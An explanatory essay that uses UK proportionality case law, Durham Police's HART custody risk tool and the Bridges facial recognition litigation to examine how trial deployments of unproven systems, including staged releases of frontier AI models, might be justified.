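# Trial Deployment and Legal Proportionality as a Model for Releasing Frontier AI in Stages

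## What does proportionality ask, and what is a staged AI release?

Proportionality is a legal test that judges in Britain, Canada and much of Europe use to decide whether a public body has good enough reason to interfere with someone's rights. They look at what the body was trying to do, whether it had to go so far, and whether the harm outweighs the good. In a staged AI release, the developer first opens a new model to a few users, or for a few uses, and widens access later.

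Proportionality and staged release share a practical difficulty, because much of what a new system does to people becomes clear only when people use it. A police force cannot be sure how its officers will treat a computer's risk scores until they have scores in front of them, and a developer cannot foresee everything that strangers will do with a model. May someone expose people to a system partly to find out what it does to them? The ordinary proportionality test gives no ready answer, because it requires a court to compare harm with benefit, and nobody has measured either for an unproven system. Under experimental proportionality, a 2018 proposal about a British police algorithm, an unproven system may pass if its operators control its use and limit how long it runs. The proposal adjusts the ordinary test, which is described next.

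### The four questions

The leading British authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury ordered everyone in the British financial sector to stop dealing with an Iranian bank because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. Five of the nine judges struck the order down, largely because the Treasury could not explain why it had picked out this bank when comparable banks posed the same risk. Lord Reed was one of the four who would have upheld it. His wording of the test won all the same: the whole court approved it as a statement of principle, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013). Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, restated it in an Oxford lecture thirteen years later, by which time he was the court's president. A court has to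 settle four things:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to that aim?
3. Could the body have used something less intrusive without giving up too much of the aim?
4. Does the harm to the people affected outweigh the importance of the aim, counted only so far as the measure will actually advance it?

The second question is easy to satisfy, because the government need only show that its chosen means logically further the goal. On the third, Lord Reed warned judges against applying the test too eagerly. He quoted an American judge, Harry Blackmun, who thought that any judge with a little imagination could come up with something slightly milder than what the legislature chose. This is why the third question includes the proviso that a milder measure must not give up too much of the aim.

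The last part of the fourth question is hard to apply to an unproven system. Even a good aim carries no weight in the balance if the measure does not advance it, so the court needs some idea of how well the measure works.

### A visa rule, taken through the steps

Nobody had that idea in the case that led to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Quila and another)* (2011). In November 2008 the Home Office raised the minimum age for getting a visa to settle in Britain as a spouse, or for sponsoring one, from 18 to 21. Ministers said they wanted to deter forced marriages, not control immigration. But the rule also applied to Mr Quila, a Chilean, and Ms Jeffery, a British citizen, who had married by choice. She gave up a university place to study languages, and the couple went to live in Chile and then in Ireland. The rule also kept out a Pakistani woman, Bibi, who could not join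 her husband in Britain. Both couples relied on their right to respect for family life.

The government could easily justify the rule's aim, since protecting people from forced marriage is important. Lord Wilson, who gave the leading judgment, also accepted that the rule was rationally connected to that aim, though he called the number of marriages deterred "highly debatable". The evidence before the UK Supreme Court was mixed. Karma Nirvana, a group that supports victims, told a parliamentary committee that young callers to its helpline welcomed the extra "breathing space". Southall Black Sisters, which does similar work, said the rule increased the pressure on victims to stay in abusive situations. A prosecutor relayed reports that several hundred women had escaped forced marriage and that fraud involving foreign birth certificates had increased.

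The government lost at the third step, which the court then put as whether the rule went no further than necessary. Lord Wilson compared the rule with an earlier scheme against sham marriages, under which certain migrants needed the Home Secretary's written permission to marry. The House of Lords had rejected that scheme because it was a blanket ban on whole categories of people, whether their marriages were sham or real, and the visa rule was similarly blunt. Lady Hale had remarked in the earlier case that officials thought it too difficult and expensive to tell sham marriages from real ones.

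The government lost at the fourth step as well. Lord Wilson thought it clear that the rule obstructed vastly more genuine marriages, for up to three years each, than it deterred forced ones. He called the rule a "sledge-hammer" and said the Home Secretary had never addressed this imbalance or tried to measure it. Counsel (2012) adds that a parliamentary committee had recommended delaying the change until there was more research.

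Four judges took this view. Lord Brown dissented, arguing that nobody could ever count forced marriages well enough to settle whether the rule deterred them. According to UK Human Rights Blog (2011), he asked whether a minister should lose a policy, which other European countries had also adopted, because the matter was "just too difficult and uncertain". He would have left the judgment to elected politicians.

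The judges disagreed about who should lose when the facts are missing. The majority thought it should be the body that interferes with the right, while Lord Brown's approach meant that, in practice, the couples would lose. The majority did not demand certainty, but it counted against the minister that she had not tried to find out, which leaves some room for a public body that does try. Lord Brown's point is a problem for that body too, because if nobody can measure the rule's effect, a trial would not have measured it either.

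### From Germany to Britain by way of Canada

Reed traced the idea behind the test to Aristotle and found it in Magna Carta, which in 1215 required a free man's fine for a trivial offence to match the degree of the offence. The working standard for public law comes from Germany, where administrative courts developed the idea into a structured check on official acts, called *Verhältnismäßigkeit*. The European Union's court and the European Court of Human Rights adopted it from Germany in a looser form.

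British judges took the numbered steps of their proportionality test from Canada. David Oakes faced a statute that presumed anyone possessing narcotics intended to traffic in them, and an accused who could not disprove this risked life imprisonment. In *R v Oakes* (1986), as LawNow recounts, the Supreme Court of Canada found the presumption irrational because possessing a very small quantity of a drug does not suggest an intention to sell it. The law failed the rational-connection step, even though that step is a low bar.

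The fourth and final step of the Canadian test was to balance society's interests against those of individuals. British judges first adopted a version, from a Privy Council case reported in 1999, that left this step out. Reed says the court first clearly acknowledged it in *Bank Mellat*, although it had already applied it in *Quila* two years earlier. He considers the step essential for a reason he takes from Beverley McLachlin, then Canada's chief justice: the first three steps all start from the law's purpose, and only the fourth takes full account of how badly the law hurts people.

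A court can ask the question and still give the harm little weight. McLachlin gave that explanation in a case about Alberta's rule that every driving licence must carry a photograph, which some believers said the Bible forbade. The court upheld the rule. Ginn (2015), in *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony*, credited the majority with reviving a step that courts had largely ignored, but thought the majority had arguably played down the incidental harm that laws do in pursuit of wider goals.

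### What a court settles before any balancing

A court reaches the four questions only if the interference has a proper basis in law, which is known as the legality requirement. People must be able to find the law and foresee how it will affect them, and the law must not give officials so much discretion that they can set its limits as they please.

Reed's example is *Craig*, decided in 2022. The United States wanted Craig extradited to stand trial for alleged securities fraud. Parliament had enacted the forum bar, which can stop an extradition when much of the alleged conduct took place in Britain, but the government had unlawfully failed to bring it into force. The extradition was therefore not "in accordance with the law", and Craig won his appeal without the court doing any weighing.

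Judges disagree about how much the legality requirement covers. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by Lorraine Gallagher for Judicial Review* (2019) dealt with the disclosure of past convictions and cautions. Lord Sumption confined legality to accessibility and foreseeability. Lord Kerr, in a separate judgment that the UKSC Blog describes, also required a scheme's safeguards to work well enough for someone to assess whether the interference is proportionate, but the majority did not follow him. On his view, a scheme whose effects nobody could check would presumably fail before the balancing began.

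An operator must show that it has legal authority to run a trial before a court will consider the trial's small size and short duration, which bear on necessity and balance. Judges have relied on this requirement of legal authority in litigation over police facial recognition.

Whether proportionality applies also depends on the kind of right. The European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998, expresses some rights in absolute terms. Reed's examples are the ban on torture, the right to life and the right to a fair trial. Other rights, including privacy and family life, religion, and freedom of expression, are qualified, so a state may limit them if it acts under a law and the limit is "necessary in a democratic society". Proportionality applies mainly to qualified rights, though Reed adds that courts can take the same approach to some rights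 without an express qualification, such as the right to a fair trial. A government cannot, however, justify torture by limiting it to a small, time-limited pilot.

The Act makes it unlawful for public authorities to breach these rights. A private AI developer is not ordinarily a public authority, so the four questions do not legally bind it, and anyone who applies them to a company's release is borrowing a way of reasoning. Reed calls the Act a failsafe. Ordinary law, such as defamation and nuisance, usually protects people first.

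### How far judges trust the decision-maker

A court decides for itself whether a measure is proportionate, but it gives weight to the views of whoever adopted it. Reed says the weight depends on that body's expertise and constitutional responsibility compared with the court's own. He also notes that the European Court of Human Rights allows a state more room when it can see that the national authorities thought the matter through. In *Quila* the court had little to defer to. Lady Hale said the minister's views would receive "appropriate respect" but could not be decisive, and Lord Wilson found that the minister had never made a judgement about the imbalance.

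By contrast, the UK Supreme Court upheld a measure of uncertain effect in *Shvidler (Appellant) v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). The government had frozen a British citizen's assets worldwide as part of its sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The majority accepted that it was hard to tell whether the freeze had influenced the Russian government or ever would. But because the aim was so important and ministers were better placed than judges to assess foreign affairs, the government had only to show that the freeze made some plausible contribution. The majority also held that, because ministers kept the sanctions under constant review, judges should consider evidence right up to the hearing. That ought to help any public body that means to learn as it goes, but British judges defer readily on foreign policy, and the ruling may not extend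 far beyond it.

Lord Leggatt dissented. He found no rational connection between freezing this man's assets and the aim, and he thought that judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to the government's own view that it has struck a fair balance. He disliked the phrase "fair balance" because it assumes a common measure for society's gains and one person's losses, when rights exist to limit such trades. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Shvidler* (2025) finds his criticism partly unfair, since the majority did make its own assessment, and doubts that his alternative (asking whether the interference is just) would differ much in practice. His objection is still a problem for anyone who defends a trial by what it teaches, because everybody may gain from the knowledge while the harm falls on the people exposed.

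### Gradual release and trial release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model may write software, answer medical questions and draft letters, and that its developer does not decide in advance who will use it or for what. In a staged release, the developer first makes such a model available to a few users or for a few uses, and widens access later.

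A release can meet that definition without anyone learning from it. A developer may start small because it is short of computers, or because some customers will pay for early access. The same would have been true if the Home Office had raised the age in the visa rule one year at a time, to 19, then 20, then 21. Ministers would have learned nothing about the question that lost them the case unless somebody had counted forced marriages and separated couples before and after each rise. The gradual change would have protected nobody unless ministers had been willing to stop at 19 if the figures were bad.

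A trial deployment is the real-world use of an unproven system on people, limited in scale or time, with gathering evidence as one of its stated aims. The aim has to be stated because almost any release yields some evidence, such as user complaints, logs and press reports of embarrassing cases. A gate is a decision point between two stages, at which the developer must show specified evidence before exposing more people to the system.

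Two developers might each open a model to a thousand businesses in March and to the public in June. The first checks that its servers can handle the load and goes ahead. In February, the second writes down what it wants to learn, such as how often customers get past the model's safeguards and obtain help breaking into computer networks. It arranges to record the attempts, sets the rate above which it will not go ahead with the June release, and names the person who will decide. Both follow the same schedule, but only the second is running a trial deployment, because its June release depends on a limit it set in advance.

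By June the second developer should have more evidence about harm and benefit than the Home Secretary had in *Quila*. It will have got that evidence by exposing its customers, and the owners of any networks they attacked, to the model. Lord Brown's doubt applies to the developer too. If nobody can count the harm that matters most, the developer cannot meet the condition it wrote down in February, and somebody will have to decide in June without the evidence that condition requires.

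## Where did the case for trying out unproven systems come from?

Experimental proportionality comes from *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), an article about a computer model that Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, ran on people it had just arrested. The article considered how the law might let public bodies use unproven algorithms "in a controlled and time-limited way". Marion Oswald and Jamie Grace are legal academics. Of the other two authors, Geoffrey Barnes, of the University of Cambridge, had developed the model with the force, and Sheena Urwin was the force's head of criminal justice. Some of the people asking for legal room to experiment were therefore running the experiment themselves, though this does not make their argument wrong.

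### A forecast in the custody suite

After an arrest in England and Wales, a custody officer decides whether to bail the suspect, hold them, prosecute or deal with the matter out of court. Officers had a guide for scoring the seriousness of the current offence, but it did not predict future offending. In a 2016 master's thesis, *Algorithmic forecasting of offender dangerousness for police custody officers*, Urwin argued for adding a forecast. Police forces had lost £1.7 billion of central funding in six years, and Urwin thought accurate forecasts would make officers' decisions more consistent and help forces concentrate on the few people who cause most of the harm.

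The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) sorted suspects into three groups. "High" meant that the person would probably commit a serious offence within two years, "moderate" that they would commit only a less serious one, and "low" that they would commit none. The developers built HART using about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, for which they already knew what the suspects had done next. They described each event with 34 predictors. According to UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending*, 29 of these concerned earlier offending, and others included age, gender and the first four characters of the postcode.

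HART is a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts a case into one of the three groups through a chain of questions about the predictors, such as how old the person was at their first offence. The trees differ because each is trained on a different random selection of the data, and the forecast combines their results. HART had 509 trees with about 4.2 million decision points in total. Oswald and colleagues said the force could publish all of these, but that understanding them would take a huge amount of time.

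The forecast affected who could join Checkpoint, a programme that aimed to reduce reoffending. Suspects in the moderate group could join, but those in the high group could not. Suspects who completed the programme avoided prosecution.

The developers also had to decide which mistakes were worse. The force most feared that HART would rate a suspect low risk who then committed a serious crime, so the developers tuned the model to overestimate risk. Urwin put the rate of this worst error at 2%. As a result, HART more often rated people high risk who would never have done anything serious, and those people lost their chance to join Checkpoint.

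### How well did it forecast?

Urwin tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which the developers had used to build it. HART put 62.8% of them in the right group, compared with 68.5% when it was built. Some fall is normal, because a model fits the data it learned from better than new data. The drop was much larger for suspects who went on to commit a serious offence. HART had placed 72.6% of them in the high group when it was built, but only 52.7% in the new test. Most of the others were probably in the moderate group, which Checkpoint was for, because HART rarely made the worst error of placing such suspects in the low group.

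Oswald and colleagues call this an independent validation. The data were independent, but the tester worked for the force and Barnes supervised her thesis.

HART also used only Durham's own records, not the Police National Computer, so a suspect with a long record in a neighbouring force's area might look harmless. The paper gives this as one reason why the model should only ever advise an officer, who could look the suspect up elsewhere.

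Live forecasts began in September 2016, and the force required custody officers to record their own prediction whenever they used the model. This was sensible, since it would eventually allow a direct comparison between the officers' predictions and the model's. In early results, officers and the model agreed only 55.5% of the time. Officers avoided the extremes and put 61.4% of suspects in the moderate group.

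### What the four authors proposed

Oswald and colleagues argued that police judgement unaided by HART is also flawed, and that nobody should hold an algorithm to a standard of accuracy that no human meets. They did not claim that HART was good. According to Lawrence Sherman, a Cambridge criminologist cited in Beautridge (2020), *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Law Enforcement*, for every suspect on bail who kills someone, the police lock up tens of thousands of non-violent suspects for longer than necessary. If he is right, refusing to try a forecast also harms people.

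Police forces try out new technology anyway, often without calling it a trial. Joh (2025), writing about American surveillance technology, describes such tools as experiments on human subjects. In 2011 *Time* magazine listed the predictive policing program of Santa Cruz, California, among the year's best inventions, and almost a decade later the city became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing. These informal trials have no planned end and no agreed measure of success, so a rule that permits only controlled, time-limited use would at least be stricter.

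The article's legal analysis focuses on judicial review at common law, in which judges check how public bodies make decisions, using principles that judges developed. Grace (2019), in *'Algorithmic impropriety' in UK policing?*, sets out the objections a claimant might raise against a police algorithm. For example, an officer might follow the score and stop exercising any discretion, or might ignore relevant information missing from the model's inputs.

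In written evidence to a parliamentary committee in April 2017, Oswald and Urwin cited *Doody*, a 1993 House of Lords case about how long prisoners with life sentences must serve. The ruling required the Home Secretary to show "how his mind is working" when setting that period, and Oswald and Urwin expected British judges to demand much the same of an algorithm in a similar role. They contrasted this with *Loomis*, in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let a sentencing judge use a commercial risk score even though the defendant could not see how the software had calculated it.

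Oswald and colleagues add proportionality to these grounds. They write in their summary that some decisions would not benefit from "presumptions of proportionality". This seems to imply that, under the "experimental" version, a court would begin by assuming that other controlled, time-limited uses were proportionate. In *Quila*, the marriage visa case, the majority had required the government to justify its rule and counted the missing evidence against the government. A presumption would shift some of that burden to the person whom the police had scored.

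The authors would keep algorithms out of some decisions altogether because the effect on people's welfare and on society is too great. Their examples are decisions that may affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial. It is not obvious whether HART's use falls into this category. The model did not help a court decide whether anyone was guilty, but it affected who might avoid court. Oswald and Urwin themselves thought that the right to a fair hearing meant suspects or their lawyers should have information about its use.

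For everything else the authors offered ALGO-CARE, a checklist that Oswald had developed with the force. Its name comes from eight headings:

- Advisory: does a human officer keep the decision, in practice as well as on paper?
- Lawful: is the intrusion into privacy necessary and proportionate, and can the force demonstrate that the tool improves on the current system?
- Granularity: are the data detailed and sound enough, or do they lump people together?
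- Ownership: does the force have the rights it needs to inspect and change the software?
- Challengeable: who audits the tool once it is running, and how do the people affected find out about it?
- Accuracy: can the force check the accuracy periodically and justify the rate of each kind of error?
- Responsible: is the use fair, open to review and in the public interest?
- Explainable: can the force say how each factor affects the score, and send an expert to explain it?

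These are good questions, but nearly all of them concern control and none concerns time. The notes that accompany the checklist mention a "go/no-go" decision and regular validation, but a police force could address all eight headings without writing down when the trial ends or what result would end it. Even so, the idea spread. By 2020 Beautridge, a senior Kent Police official, was describing experimental proportionality and ALGO-CARE together as the framework that British law enforcement had developed for new AI tools.

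### What the trial produced

The comparison with custody officers became public in January 2022, when Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported Barnes's preliminary findings. They covered people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017, each followed for two years. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. Barnes said that HART did "noticeably better", and his figures for the high and low groups show wider gaps (89.8% against 81.2%, and 78.8% against 66.5%). Thompson doesn't make clear what these are percentages of, and he gives no margin of error for the overall lead of 1.6 points.

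HART was right 53.8% of the time in live use. Random guessing among its three groups would have been right a third of the time, so the campaign group Fair Trials was unfair to compare the result to flipping a coin. But HART's live accuracy was nine points lower than in the 2013 test, which was itself lower than its accuracy at construction.

Some of that fall may have happened because police acted on the forecasts. According to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, the force hoped Checkpoint would turn moderate risks into low ones. Whenever it succeeded, someone HART had rated moderate risk committed no offence, so the forecast counted as an error. Oswald and Urwin had similarly pointed out in 2017 that if police always act on the more pessimistic assessment and the suspect goes to prison, nobody can find out whether that person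 would have reoffended.

A freedom of information request revealed the scale of the trial. According to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled*, the force used HART to assess 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021, many of them more than once. HART produced 12,262 moderate ratings, 7,111 low ones and 3,292 high ones. (These add up to 22,665, although Fair Trials gives the total as 22,265.) The force did not release figures for how many of these people went on to Checkpoint or how many it charged. HART's forecasts were supposed to improve those decisions, so without the figures nobody outside the force can weigh the good it did against the harm.

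Critics objected most strongly to the data. Durham had paid the credit-reference company Experian for Mosaic, a commercial classification of the typical households in each postcode. One category was "Asian Heritage", and another, "Crowded Kaleidoscope", covered multicultural families in cramped flats and came with the sample names Abdi and Asha. Urwin had told UKAuthority that HART did not use ethnic background. Ethnicity may not have been on the list of predictors, but postcode categories like these can stand in for it.

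Fair Trials also quotes a warning about a feedback loop from a 2017 study of HART. If the police concentrate on high-risk postcodes, they arrest more people there, and the next version of the model, trained on those arrests, rates the postcodes as dangerous.

The force later removed the Mosaic data, though Grace (2023), in *Exploring algorithmic justice for policing data analytics in the United Kingdom*, notes that accounts differ on why. Four years earlier, Grace had called the criticism "perhaps overblown" for a tool still in its pilot phase, and had suggested that using commercial data might be a worthy compromise if it made such important decisions more accurate. That defence depends on how much the profiles improved accuracy, which the force could have measured by running the model on old records with and without them.

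### Controlled and time-limited?

HART did have controls. Officers still made the final decision and recorded their own forecasts, and the force changed the data after public criticism. Oswald and Urwin had said the people affected should have access to information about the tool, but in 2022 Fair Trials still found it unclear whether the force had ever told suspects that an algorithm had influenced their charges.

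The people involved with HART described its status inconsistently. In 2018 Oswald and colleagues presented it as one of the first algorithmic models that a British police force had deployed operationally. A year later Grace wrote that Durham police were training it to inform custody officers "in the future". The difference matters to the legal argument because a tool that officers do not yet act on interferes much less with people's rights.

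The dates are the weakest part of the record. Urwin had said it would take two years to get an accurate picture of HART's effectiveness, because the forecasts covered two years. The last people in the comparison entered custody in October 2017. The force could have stopped making forecasts then and waited until October 2019 for the outcomes. It kept making them until September 2020 by its own account, and until 2021 according to Fair Trials. For almost three years, and possibly longer, Durham exposed suspects to the risks of a trial without including their outcomes in the reported comparison.

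When the force stopped using the model, it said that constantly refining and refreshing it to meet ethical and legal requirements took too many resources. It did not cite a deadline or a bad result. Nobody had set out to test this, but the force found that running such a tool under proper control was expensive, although supporters had promoted these tools as a way to do more with less money.

### Can an unmeasured benefit justify a trial?

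The answer to the last of Reed's four questions depends on how far a measure will advance its aim, which nobody yet knows for an unproven tool. Experimental proportionality would let the police use the tool to find out, but they seem to need the answer before they can lawfully use it. ALGO-CARE has the same difficulty. Under "Lawful", a force must say how the tool will improve the current system and whether it can demonstrate this. In September 2016, Durham could demonstrate that HART forecast moderately well on old records, but not that it improved the current system.

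The reply is that a court can weigh the benefit a force reasonably expects, including what the force will learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force thinks its tool has a 40% chance of working. If it works, 100 more people a year will get help that keeps them out of trouble. If it fails, 100 people a year will wrongly lose that help. Using the tool for ten years, whether or not it works, would be expected to help 400 people and harm 600, a net loss of 200. Never using it would have a net result of zero.

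Suppose the force tries the tool for one year, learns for certain whether it works, and continues only if it does. The first year has an expected loss of 20 people. The next nine have an expected gain of 360, because there is a 40% chance that the tool works and helps 900 people, and otherwise the force stops using it. The trial therefore has an expected gain of 340 people overall, even though the trial year itself probably does harm. The better decision that follows the trial is what justifies it, and the force can estimate the value of that decision in advance, so the argument is not circular.

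The trial's value depends on the force acting on a reliable result. If the force would continue whatever the result, the expected loss is again 200. If the trial gives the right answer only three times in four, its value falls from 340 to 115. If the force learns nothing from the trial, it gets nothing in return for the first year's loss. A force that relies on this reply therefore has to show, before it starts, that the trial can answer the question and that the force will act on the answer. It also needs some evidence for its 40% estimate, or it could justify any trial by choosing an optimistic number.

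HART meets the last condition reasonably well. The test on 2013 records gave the force grounds for some confidence without subjecting anyone to a new decision. The other conditions are harder to satisfy. The main published result compares the model's accuracy with that of officers, and the force could have made that comparison by running HART in the background while officers recorded their own predictions without seeing its forecasts. The force would still have processed suspects' data, but no one would have lost a place on Checkpoint because of a score, and the scores would not have changed the outcomes used to check them. The availability of this less intrusive option is a problem at the third step of the ordinary test.

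Only live use can show whether officers make better decisions when they have the forecast. To test this, a force has to compare decisions made with and without the tool. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised field experiment in child protection that compared harm to children when caseworkers had an algorithm available and when they did not. Durham was capable of running this kind of study, since it ran a randomised trial of the Checkpoint programme among people whom HART had rated moderate risk, but that trial did not randomise whether officers had the forecast.

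Expected values also don't show how losses are distributed. An average can look acceptable even when a few people suffer irreversible harm, which is a good reason for the authors to exclude decisions about life and fair trials. *From wild west to responsible AI testing in the wild* (Yeung and Li, 2025) argues more generally that tests in real conditions can produce valuable evidence and still cause harm and violate rights.

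Under the 2018 proposal, the police force that wanted the trial would also have filled in the checklist. Oswald's more recent work relies less on this kind of self-assessment. *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026) is a response from PROBabLE Futures, the research project she leads, and concerns biometric technology such as facial recognition. It recommends making specified uses a criminal offence unless the user has met the legal requirements and stayed within limits set by a regulatory regime. The regime would cover the police and also private organisations whose activities are equally intrusive.

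## Do courts judge a system more leniently because it is on trial?

British judges have given a police trial some credit for being short and narrow, but they have not relaxed the rules on legal authority or discrimination for it. In the main case, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued over the force's testing of live facial recognition on crowds. He won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal but lost on proportionality, where Oswald and colleagues had expected a controlled trial to do well.

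In live facial recognition, a camera films people as they walk past. Software turns each face into a set of measurements, compares them with those of people on a watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold, an officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to send colleagues to speak to the person. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police want but produces more false alarms.

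South Wales Police led the national police testing of this technology, with Home Office funding. It used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, at large public events, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Almost all belonged to people the police had no interest in. Both sides cooperated to get guidance from the courts before the technology spread nationally. The force could not check whether it had scanned Bridges, but it accepted his word that it had on two days.

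On the first day, 21 December 2017, police parked a marked van in a busy Cardiff shopping street from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. The system's watchlists held 919 people, including nearly everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. It produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and police made two arrests. On the second day, in March 2018, cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition identified a woman who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's event. Officers told the commander she was there and took no further action.

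### Whom to look for, and where

By the time of the appeal, everyone agreed that the police had the power to use the system. They disagreed about whether the rules governing its use were precise enough to satisfy the legality requirement. Both sides accepted that a more intrusive measure needs more precise law, so the judges had to decide how intrusive facial recognition is. They put it somewhere between keeping people's DNA and fingerprints, at one extreme, and keeping written notes about people at public demonstrations, at the other. The force had compared it to ordinary photography and CCTV, but the judges gave four reasons for treating it more strictly:

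- The technology was new.
- It captured large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police.
- The data were sensitive.
- A machine processed them automatically.

The first reason is that novelty counted in favour of stricter rules here, which weakens the hope that courts will make allowances for an unproven system.

The Court of Appeal then considered who could go on a watchlist. One of the force's documents listed people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required". An outsider can check whether someone belongs in one of the first three categories, but the last could include anybody of interest to an officer. Another of the force's documents omitted that last category.

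The force had even less evidence of limits on where it could use the cameras. Its lawyer pointed to a passage explaining that "as we are testing the technology" the police had used it at all types of event, from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas. The judges replied that this described what the force had done but did not limit what it might do next. They said a limit could, for example, require the police to have reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist would be there.

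The force's explanation had some merit. A system that works at the door of an arena may fail in a crowd after dark, so there is good reason to test it in different places. But the force could have listed those places in a test plan in advance, with the purpose of each. That would have improved the test and helped the force in court.

The judges did not require an Act of Parliament. They accepted that a police force's published policy can count as law, but declined to draft one. France's parliament, by contrast, passed a temporary law for its trial of algorithmic cameras around the 2024 Olympics. South Wales Police told people that its system deleted unmatched faces almost at once, without anybody looking at them. The judges thought this crucial and hoped the rules would require it rather than merely describe it.

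### What did a short, narrow deployment earn?

Failure on legality settles a human rights claim, so the Court of Appeal did not need to consider proportionality. It did so anyway because it had heard full argument on it. The High Court had applied the four-part test and found both deployments proportionate. It stressed that the police had acted openly, for a limited time and over a limited area, to find particular people. Nobody had been wrongly arrested. The system had compared Bridges's face with the watchlists and discarded the data almost instantly, and no officer had spoken to him or tried to identify him. The Court of Appeal left the finding of proportionality in place.

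This is the best support for experimental proportionality in British case law in this area, but it is weaker than it looks. The judges were deciding only whether the High Court had gone wrong, not making a fresh assessment. Bridges's lawyer also made no submissions on the third question, whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, although that question had been a serious difficulty for HART, Durham's risk-scoring tool.

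The time limit that impressed the High Court also differed from the one in the 2018 proposal, because it applied to each deployment, at about eight hours, and not to the whole trial. The trial began in spring 2017, and the appeal judges still called it "ongoing" in August 2020. A force could repeat eight-hour deployments indefinitely and still meet the High Court's description.

A brief exchange about benefits is more useful to defenders of trials. Bridges's lawyer argued that a court should consider the benefits the police expected from a deployment as well as those it achieved. The judges said this might well be right in principle, though they noted that it would help the police and not his client. If it is right, a trial does not fail just because it caught nobody. But the exchange was about the benefit of catching wanted people on the day, whereas the case for a trial depends on the better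 decision that follows it. Nobody asked the judges to weigh that benefit, so the most distinctive part of the 2018 argument remains untested.

### Half a million slight intrusions

Bridges also argued that the High Court was wrong to weigh only the effect on him, because the cameras had scanned everyone else who walked past. His lawyer said it was common sense to include the effect on them too.

The Court of Appeal refused for two reasons. First, Bridges had complained about two specific deployments and their effect on him, so only that effect mattered. Second, the effect on each of the others was in any case as negligible as the effect on him, and a very slight impact does not become weightier because other people share it. The judges wrote, "It is not a question of simple multiplication", because balancing calls for judgement rather than arithmetic.

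This makes some sense. If one person has almost nothing to complain about, it is hard to see how a thousand such people add up to a grave injustice. The same principle can protect individuals, since it makes it harder for a government to justify ruining one person's life by adding up tiny conveniences for millions of others. But the judges applied it unevenly, because they weighed the interests of the whole community against the experience of one man.

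British judges have previously considered how many people a measure affects. In *Quila*, the marriage visa case, the government lost partly because its rule obstructed far more genuine marriages than it deterred forced ones. The appeal judges in *Bridges* said that when someone challenges a general measure, such as a policy or a piece of legislation, it may well be appropriate to weigh the impact on everyone affected. If Bridges had challenged the whole programme of deployments, the court might have weighed the effect of scanning half a million faces. He would still have had to answer the objection that half a million negligible effects may add up to very little.

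The principle fits rare but serious harms much less well. In *Bridges* everybody suffered the same slight intrusion. Suppose instead that a system badly injures one user in 100,000 and leaves the rest unharmed. If 10,000 people use it, probably nobody gets hurt. If 50 million use it, about 500 people do. The risk to any one user is the same in both cases, and a judge who looked only at that risk might call it negligible both times. The victims could sue, but only after they had been injured, and each court would consider only one of the hundreds of injuries.

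A court's refusal to multiply the harm to each person by the number of people affected also creates a problem for the defence of trials. The usual reason for exposing 10,000 people before 50 million is that fewer will come to harm, and such a court has no obvious reason to give a trial credit for that. The High Court did praise the "limited footprint" of the Cardiff deployments, which suggests that numbers influence judges even when they decline to count them.

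### The statistics that the force had deleted

The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Researchers had found that some facial recognition software makes more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities. Bridges complained that South Wales Police had never properly checked its software for this problem, though he did not allege that the software had it.

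The High Court had been lenient about this, citing the trial deployment among its reasons. It found "an air of unreality" in the complaint because there was no firm evidence that this software was biased. It added that the force was keeping the matter under review as the trial went on, and that this was what the duty required "in the context of a trial process".

The Court of Appeal disagreed on both points. It said that asking for evidence of bias before requiring anyone to look for it "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to make public bodies look. It also held that the duty does not change when something is a trial. If anything, the judges said, gathering the relevant information before or during a trial is all the more important. The duty requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to find out what they do not yet know, but it does not require the impossible.

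South Wales Police thought it had taken such steps. One of its officers, Dominic Edgell, had gone through the alerts from roughly a year of deployments, up to June 2018:

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| All | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

Alerts about women were more often wrong. Edgell explained that many of these false alerts involved two watchlist faces so generic that they resembled a lot of people. He found hardly any difference by ethnicity, with white northern Europeans making up 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones. He concluded that he had seen no bias.

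The judges said Edgell was working from the wrong statistics, because he knew who had set off an alert but not who had walked past. About 205 of the 208 false alerts concerned white northern Europeans, and three concerned everyone else. If 100,000 white northern Europeans had passed the cameras, the software would have wrongly flagged about two in every thousand of them. If 500 other people had passed, it would have wrongly flagged six in every thousand of them, a rate three times as high. If 5,000 had passed, the rate would have been less than one in a thousand, and the bias would have run the other way. Edgell's figures are consistent with bias in either direction.

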